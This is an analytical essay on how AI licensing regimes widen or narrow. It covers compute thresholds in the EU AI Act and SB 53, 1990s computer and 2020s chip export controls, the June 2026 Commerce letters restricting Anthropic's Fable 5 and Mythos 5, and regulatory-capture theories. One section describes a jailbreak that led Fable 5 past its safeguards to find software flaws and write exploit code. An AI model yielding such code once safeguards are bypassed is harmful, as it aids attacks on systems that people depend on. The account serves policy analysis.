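If the threshold rises with the frontier, the law keeps covering a handful of companies. But in year 4 it exempts a model trained with 10,000 times the compute then needed to create the original danger. The legislature would have to explain why a model that was too dangerous to release without permission in year 0 needs no permission in year 4.

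If the threshold follows the danger, the law covers every model that can do what worried the legislature. By year 4 that includes any model costing more than about $2 million to train, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. A license meant for a few very large companies would then cover ordinary developers, as the critic predicted, although nobody had acted in bad faith or abandoned the original reason.

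If the threshold stays at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the law gradually covers more companies but still misses dangerous models trained with between 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Whether growth in coverage under a fixed threshold counts against licensing depends on why the threshold was chosen. If 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP marked the start of danger, a general-purpose model that exceeds it in year 4 should be at least as capable as those that exceeded it in year 0, so there is the same reason to license it. If the threshold served only to identify the leading developers, that reason does not apply to developers who cross it later. The history of 10<sup>26</sup> fits the second purpose better, so Maldonado has grounds to complain that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred.

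### Ways out of the dilemma

A law could set a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. A law could also cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for instance, calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

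This gives an agency a workload it can plan for, and it limits coverage better than any fixed number does. But it is another form of the frontier-following threshold in the table, so it exempts the same dangerous models. It also makes a developer's duties depend on its rivals. A laboratory can calculate its own compute, but it could gain or lose an exemption because of a competitor's secret training run, whose size it may not know. The choice of a tenth, or of ten models, is also a drafted limit, so a later legislature could change it to a hundredth, or to fifty models, without claiming that anything had become more dangerous.

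*Capability tests.* Maldonado would have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risk, and to update the definition regularly. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen does not go out of date when training gets cheaper. It applies to any model with that ability, however cheap to train, so coverage grows automatically as the ability spreads.

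A dangerous ability may spread quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, scored about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, everyone who adapts it has a model above the threshold. Licensing would have to cover all of them, or cover only the original developer and leave the copies unregulated.

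Someone must also decide which models to test. If a compute cutoff determines this, it must fall as efficiency improves, to about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in year 4 of the example. Far more developers would then have to test their models than before, even if few models failed and needed a license.

*Company-based triggers.* Coverage would also expand under Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger of $1 billion in yearly research spending. Epoch estimates that investment in the largest training run grows about threefold a year. A company spending $100 million a year on research would cross $1 billion in 25 months if its spending grew at that rate. The trigger would never cover the $1.7 million training run in the example. Indexing the trigger to total industry spending would stop the expansion in coverage, but would make it another relative threshold.

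The best reason for letting a threshold rise is that defenses may improve enough that society no longer needs licensing to protect it from the older abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the largest investors in compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and that governments and companies can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Under Anderljung and colleagues' test of added risk, the license should stop covering models with that ability once those defenses are in place.

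This works only if the defense is in place before the ability becomes cheap or free. For a model that finds flaws in software, defenders might have the six or seven months by which open models trail closed ones. A company with an up-to-date cloud service can repair a flaw in that time. A hospital with old equipment may not be able to, and protecting a population against an engineered virus could take years. A regime that relied on improving defenses would therefore have to relax its threshold one danger at a time.

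Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They detected no rise in the share who had experienced one. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary crime, but three months is a short period, and a poll of individuals provides little evidence about attacks on power grids. The result also doesn't show whether defenses are good or attackers have not yet tried.

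Only the argument from defenses gives a principled reason to raise the threshold, and it requires someone to check the defenses. The other approaches can make a regime cheaper or more stable, but regulators must still choose between exempting the old danger and covering many more people.

### Who may change the threshold

The EU AI Act gives most of this choice to the European Commission. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a model can do the same with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since the same money buys more compute.

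The words "state of the art" suggest that the European Commission should adjust the threshold as the frontier advances, and the Commission reads them that way. In its published answers on the act, it says it may change the threshold or add others so that the law continues to single out the most advanced models. In effect, it has chosen to keep coverage small. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the act contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically, and reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

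The Commission had not used this power by the summer of 2026. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still has 10<sup>25</sup>, the number the EU institutions agreed on in December 2023. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year since then, they would be about seventy times larger. The Commission left the number unchanged even though it had outside experts write six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

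Some models above the threshold can be exempted without changing it. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer whose model exceeds the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks, but allows the developer to argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays covered. This procedure could work for two or three models a year, but if dozens of developers had equally good arguments, a new threshold would work much better.

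The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in Annex XIII of the act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* summarizes these as including the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. The number of users relates more to how far a harm could spread than to what the model can do, so a popular model of modest ability might qualify. The Commission may also amend the criteria. A designated developer has to wait six months and offer new reasons before it can request a reassessment.

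No designation of a smaller model has become widely known. The power to designate is harder to monitor than the power to change the threshold, because a new threshold would appear in the statute, while a designation would appear in a list that the Commission must publish subject to trade secret protection.

Article 7 covers changes to the list in Annex III of "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring and education. The Commission may add a use that falls within one of eight areas if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It may remove a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

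The condition for adding a use looks like a principled limit, because it ties new coverage to the danger that justified the old. The comparison also weakens the limit, because if the legislators list one fairly mild use, every other use that is equally mild becomes eligible. Removing a use can be hard to justify, since taking away any safeguard could lower protection a little. The limit of eight areas is firmer, because only the legislators can add a ninth. Only they can add to the act's list of banned practices, too.

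The first yearly review suggests no rush to expand coverage. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), Annex III was still as the legislators had written it. Many member states saw no need to change it, and seven confirmed this in writing. One member state suggested banning AI systems for developing or distributing malware, but the Commission thought other laws already covered the risk and only marked the idea for monitoring. The states' main reason for leaving Annex III unchanged was that the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so the review is weak evidence of how the Commission will act once they do.

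The Commission changes the compute threshold, the criteria in Annex XIII and the list in Annex III through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. Either body can also revoke the delegation. They can block changes that narrow coverage as easily as changes that widen it, so Parliament could stop the Commission from raising the compute threshold or from adding a use to Annex III. This check does not apply when the Commission designates a single model, which it does by individual decision.

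California gives officials much less power. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 nobody could say how the department would approach the task. Officials can't widen the law on their own, but coverage will still grow with the industry unless legislators act.

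### The computer threshold that kept rising

In the 1990s, when computing power was increasing quickly, the United States required companies to get a license to export computers that exceeded a certain number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It feared that foreign governments would use these computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In 1994, the government raised the minimum speed in its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

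In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The table lists the license thresholds for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, by the date the president announced them.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
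| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. For almost four of those years it stayed the same while ordinary computers got faster, and by 1999 Apple could advertise a desktop machine as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. The government then raised the threshold five times in two and a half years.

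Congress had slowed the process. In 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and it made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that figure. In 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days. The wait was meant to protect national security, but it also kept more and more ordinary computers under the rule in the meantime.

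The regime began with something close to a principled test. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a threshold makes sense only if it is higher than the performance of computers too common to control and lower than the performance that some important military use requires. If common computers become fast enough for all the important military uses, no threshold can meet both conditions, and there is no longer a case for the license.

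Frontier AI could reach the same point. If open-weight models can do everything that a license was meant to keep from attackers, no enforceable threshold will cover the danger. Under the test, officials would then need to drop the license or find a different reason for it, which is a more definite stopping point than any in current AI law.

Officials paid more attention to the lower end of the range than the upper. They raised the threshold as faster computers became widely available. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) that the president had not properly assessed what military uses the computers this released from control might have. American laboratories had designed nuclear weapons on machines far slower than 7,000 MTOPS, so raising the threshold did not remove the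 original danger.

In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the auditors also explained that a country could get around the threshold by linking many slower computers, none of which needed a license, into a system faster than any it could have bought without one. Small AI models pose a similar problem for a threshold based on training compute.

This history contradicts the claim that a licensing threshold can only tighten. A president could raise this one without a new statute, and presidents of both parties did. The history does support the other half of the dilemma, because the government kept the license requirement limited by giving up control over computers it had once treated as dangerous. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different performance measure but kept the license requirement.

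## How export licensing spread from chips to AI models

The Commerce Department, which licensed exports of fast computers in the 1990s, began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. In January 2025 it extended the requirement to some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use two of its models. It also dropped several controls over these years, so this history contains evidence both for and against the view that licensing expands over time.

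### How an export license works

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter compares its product with the technical specifications on the list, then checks whether the matching entry requires a license for the destination country. If it does, the exporter applies, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Under the regulations, they start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither, so the government can loosen the regime by changing the presumption and leaving the technical thresholds alone. Exporting without a required license is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

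Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States may count as exporting it to her home country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* This is called a deemed export. For example, if a laboratory in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on its staff who is not a permanent resident of the United States, the law treats this as an export to India.

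The bureau can also impose a license requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, which covers a particular product, buyer or use. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and broader public restrictions have often followed.

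Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not necessarily go through the same interagency process as a license (S&P Global, 2026). One of the four departments that may have to review a license application can therefore impose the license requirement on its own.

A company that receives a letter has few ways to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which businesses normally use to contest an agency's decision as arbitrary. The company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

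### Chip thresholds and the gaps in them

The 2022 rules were meant to keep Chinese firms from getting the chips that train and run AI models. Some commentators described the policy as "choking off" Chinese AI, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Private letters to Nvidia and AMD had already stopped sales of their best chips that August, and the October rule made the restrictions public and applied them generally.

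Under the rule, a chip needed a license if it both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a license. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same score but a transfer rate of 400, and needed no license to sell it.

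In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a license. A chip scoring only 1,600 also needed one if its score divided by its area in square millimeters was at least 5.92, which stopped buyers from combining many small, dense chips. Both changes closed gaps in the existing rule. The bureau also added targets by extending the license requirement to more than 40 additional countries, because it feared that chips sold there would be resold to China.

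The new rule also had a lower band, covering chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both tests. Its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In December 2024 the bureau controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory itself, and in April 2025 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

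Nvidia was able to bring the H20 back to China without redesigning it. In July 2025, officials reversed their earlier refusal and told the company they would grant licenses, and in August they agreed to do so in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The license requirement stayed in place.

President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. By May, Commerce had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese buyers.

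Between October 2025 and July 2026 the bureau added no company to its export blacklist, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. Over the same period the bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Judged by the number of blacklisted companies, the regime could appear to have stopped growing, even though the budget request pointed to stricter enforcement.

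### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close allies and small orders. Most other countries would have a limited supply, with a standard national allowance through 2027 of 790 million points on the performance score, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in third countries, but it also limited exports to Switzerland and India.

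The rule also controlled the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This followed from the reason for the chip controls, which was to prevent China from training advanced models. Selling China the finished weights would defeat that purpose.

The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The second exemption resembles the test of added risk that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because an adversary gains little from stealing weights if it can download better ones. It comes closer to a principled limit than most in AI law, since the rule would have automatically stopped covering older closed models as open models improved. The rule would also have imposed little burden at first, because no known model had yet crossed its threshold.

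On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's duties were to begin, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. The difference could matter to a later administration, because resuming enforcement of a rule that was never formally rescinded is easier than writing a new one.

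| Date | Change | Technical trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for AI chips to China | Score of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | Added a target |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule | Score of 4,800, or lower scores with high density | Closed a gap and added countries |
| December 2024 | License for high-bandwidth memory | Memory bandwidth per square millimeter | Added a target |
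| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | The chip scores, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for closed weights | Closed gaps and added a target |
| April 2025 | Letter on the H20 | The H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth | Closed a gap |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule abandoned | None | Withdrew controls |
| July–August 2025 | Licenses for the H20 | Unchanged | Loosened a control |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Loosened a control |
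| June 12, 2026 | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None; the letter named the models | Added a target |
| June 26 and 30, 2026 | Letters releasing the two models | None | Withdrew the control in two steps |

The October 2023 rule and the April 2025 letter closed gaps that had exempted Nvidia's chips for China, for the same reason as in 2022. The loosening is harder to reconcile with that reason, because the H200 is far better for training AI than the A100. As with the computer thresholds of the 1990s, the government limited the regime partly by allowing sales it had once considered too dangerous.

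### A voluntary test, then a license by letter

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In it, he promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Developers could choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Officials had 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out.

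A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that watched for dangerous requests and blocked them.

Accounts differ on whether officials agreed to the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac.

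On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it, until further notice, to get a license before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not explain what had made that risk urgent.

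Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order had led it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

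The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the exploit demonstration.

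More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained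 under the order.

On June 30, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

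OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6, though Commerce is not known to have sent it a letter. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI released the model publicly in July.

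### Whether using a model is an export

Model weights fit export law fairly well, because a company that sends them abroad has exported the model itself. But a person who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, without ever receiving the weights.

Commerce had treated remote use of this kind as outside its powers. According to Mayer Brown, it told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

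Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce's best reply is that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to distill it, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the rule excludes object code despite the chance of reconstruction, so it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a model's answers a deemed export.

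Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on answers about cyberattacks, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

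The word "export" is one of the statute's few firm limits on licensing. If answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, licensing could extend to much of the American software industry. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI services over the internet could face similar treatment, especially one whose product finds software flaws.

The people the order covered also did not match either of the dangers that could explain it. If the danger was foreign military intelligence, requiring a license for users in China and Russia made sense, but requiring one for a Canadian accountant or a British engineer at Anthropic needed a further reason. Officials had a partial reason, because they worried that some of Anthropic's partners in allied countries had close links to China. Semafor reported that one of these partners was a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry would justify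 examining the partners, but not excluding every foreigner.

If the jailbreak was the danger, the order covered too few people, because an American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one. The Commerce Department applied the order to foreigners because it had a power over them. That limit disappeared within hours because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

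### The case for the order and the case against it

The administration's case begins with the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and it acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Three days after Fable 5's release, officials knew that a respected company had got past some of the model's safeguards. The flaws the company found were minor, but officials had reason to worry about what a hostile government might find next. Anthropic could turn the model back on if they acted mistakenly, but they could not undo an attack on a hospital or a bank if they mistakenly waited.

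According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and called the license a last resort. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, as the office that makes such assessments.

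The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have mainly Anthropic's account of the tests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with access to the other models could have tried to repeat its comparison if the prompts were public. If its results are right, the technique added almost no risk, and the order fails the test of added risk. The administration would then have to rely on the fear of a worse jailbreak. That fear has some basis, but by Anthropic's account it applies to every model with safeguards, so it does not justify an order that covers only two of them.

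The government's choice of target also suggested that the order might be retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This does not prove retaliation, and the limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against it. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government could compare how it treated the two companies.

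Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, accepted that the danger was real but objected to how officials were handling it. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay that opens by saying it does not represent OpenAI's views, he described the June 2 order as a licensing regime in practice, despite its voluntary label. He wrote that nobody, including the officials who would grant approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He also doubted that the officials had the expertise to decide, because the administration had dismissed the testing center's new head within days and had reportedly stopped much of the center's staff from working.

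Ball predicted that officials would keep refusing approval until they had some standard for safety. That prediction looks too pessimistic, since they approved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, but they published no criteria that the next applicant could use. Ball also argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 90 days, an 18-day suspension removes a fifth of it.

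The Cato Institute objects more to the government's power than to its competence. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The first claim fits the June letters well. Lutnick imposed the requirement without a hearing, and Spencer Fane notes that even the letter withdrawing it set no criteria for reimposing it and gave no right of appeal. The claim about expression is less settled, because a model that can write working attack code does more than express ideas. Still, the customer who sued made a related argument, that a model's answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law generally protects.

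On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so it did not object to licensing as such. Some of the criticism in Congress was also about method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Bills before Congress would restrict such orders.

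### No threshold, and only 18 days

An advantage of a license requirement that names two models, compared with a compute threshold, is that its coverage does not grow with the industry. Lutnick would have had to write another letter to cover a third model. Officials can also write such a letter in response to a particular flaw and withdraw it once the company has fixed the flaw.

But with a threshold, developers know in advance whether they need a license, and critics have a specific number to dispute. Nvidia could calculate that the A800 was legal, and Congress could debate whether 2,000 MTOPS was too low. Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that Fable 5 would need a license, and other developers could not tell from the letter whether their own models would be next. The letter also took the government very little effort to write, so having to write a new one each time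 does little to restrain it.

The quick withdrawal is evidence against the idea that the state never gives up a licensing power once it has used it. Commerce ended the control before any court ruled on it, and its spokesman said the partial release after two weeks proved that it had acted quickly. But the pressure to end the control was unusually strong. The order had cut off hundreds of millions of users, angered allied governments, and threatened confidence in an industry that the administration wanted to promote. A license requirement for an obscure product might have lasted much longer.

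Whether licensing expanded also depends on what one counts. The number of models that needed an export license for use by foreigners went from zero to two and back to zero. But at the start of June, Anthropic had no known duty to agree with Commerce on how to release future models, and by the end of the month it had promised to work on such an agreement, under threat of another letter. Officials' discretion also grew. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary program, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global.

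The episode fits both rival theories about why licensing expands. Ball had warned that if Congress wrote no narrow rule for frontier AI, security officials would eventually use a broader power, and they did. A critic in Friedman's tradition can answer that they could only because Congress had already given them a licensing power for other purposes. In 2018, Congress had authorized interim controls on emerging technologies. According to an expert Reuters consulted, Commerce had never used that authority before it wrote to Anthropic.

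## Who gains from wider or narrower licensing

The people who will need a license are often the ones who lobby for it, although Anthropic did not ask for the license that Lutnick imposed on it in June 2026. One way to explain why a regime widens or narrows is therefore to ask who gains from the change. The beneficiaries may be companies inside the regime, campaigners who fear the danger, or officials who want to avoid blame.

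### Companies that want to keep rivals out

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He asked why companies seek rules from the state instead of money. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He explained that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery that opened to collect it. Control over entry keeps newcomers out, so he expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek such control.

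He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight by then. Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses too little from any one rule to study it, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign in its favor.

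The theory also predicts that licensing will fail where customers are few and organized, because they will fight it. Veterinarians work mainly for livestock farmers, and states with more livestock licensed them later. Stigler also found that occupations serving a national market, such as engineers and college teachers, had no license or only a partial one.

Stigler's statistics are weaker than his examples. For 11 occupations, he tested whether states licensed the occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted the results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket calls the evidence crude and points out that political scientists and historians had described the same behavior years earlier. People now call this behavior regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J.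 Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

### Campaigners and profiteers on the same side

Stigler's theory leaves out people who support a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) includes them. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, Yandle had expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists and bootleggers both support. The Baptists provide a moral case for the law, while the bootleggers get a day without legal competition.

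Regulators have their own reasons to like such a law. Yandle thinks they try to minimize their mistakes, the work of enforcement and trouble with legislators. A simple rule that applies to everyone gives them fewer decisions to get wrong. A compute threshold has the same appeal, even if it is a flawed measure of danger.

The presence of bootleggers can help explain the form a rule takes, but it does not show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. When several rules would serve the campaigners' purpose, their commercial allies have a reason to push for the one that restricts competition. The Baptists might have accepted a campaign to educate people about drink, but that would have earned the bootleggers nothing.

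Similar coalitions can narrow a regime. Libertarians had been objecting to export licensing on principle, and when the government loosened its controls on AI chips in 2025 and 2026, Nvidia gained sales in China and the government negotiated a share of the revenue. Somebody usually profits whether a regime is wide or narrow, so critics of licensing need more than evidence that somebody profits from a wide one.

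### Blame for approving and blame for refusing

An official who approves a harmful product may face its victims at a congressional hearing, but if she blocks a useful one, the people it would have helped may never learn of it. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits if safe, but do $100 billion of damage if it causes a disaster. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, approval is worthwhile for society when 100*p* < 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 9 percent. The table shows how that cutoff changes if the official feels only part of the blame for one kind of mistake.

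| Share of the damage she answers for | Share of the lost benefit she answers for | She approves if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 9% |
| All | One tenth | 1% |
| One tenth | All | 50% |

In the second row, she refuses every model with a risk between 1 and 9 percent, although the public would be better off with them. This is the usual argument that agencies are too cautious, and it is most often made about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reviewers don't become famous for approving a good drug a year early, but the FDA's Frances Kelsey became a national hero after she held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad.

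The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a more complicated account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the agency. He attributes much of the FDA's behavior to concern for its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists blamed the agency for deaths caused by delay, and it opened faster routes to approval. Carpenter and two colleagues also found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Fear of being blamed for delay had pushed reviewers toward approval.

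The third row of the table may describe frontier AI better than the second. Investigators may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model, so the official who approved the model might escape blame. But users of a popular model notice at once if the government takes it away, as the Commerce Department found with Fable 5.

How blame affects coverage is less clear. An agency that expects blame for any disaster in its field has a reason to seek power over exempt products. But if the public blames it only for products it has approved, it may prefer to leave a difficult technology to someone else.

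### Seventy years of occupational licensing

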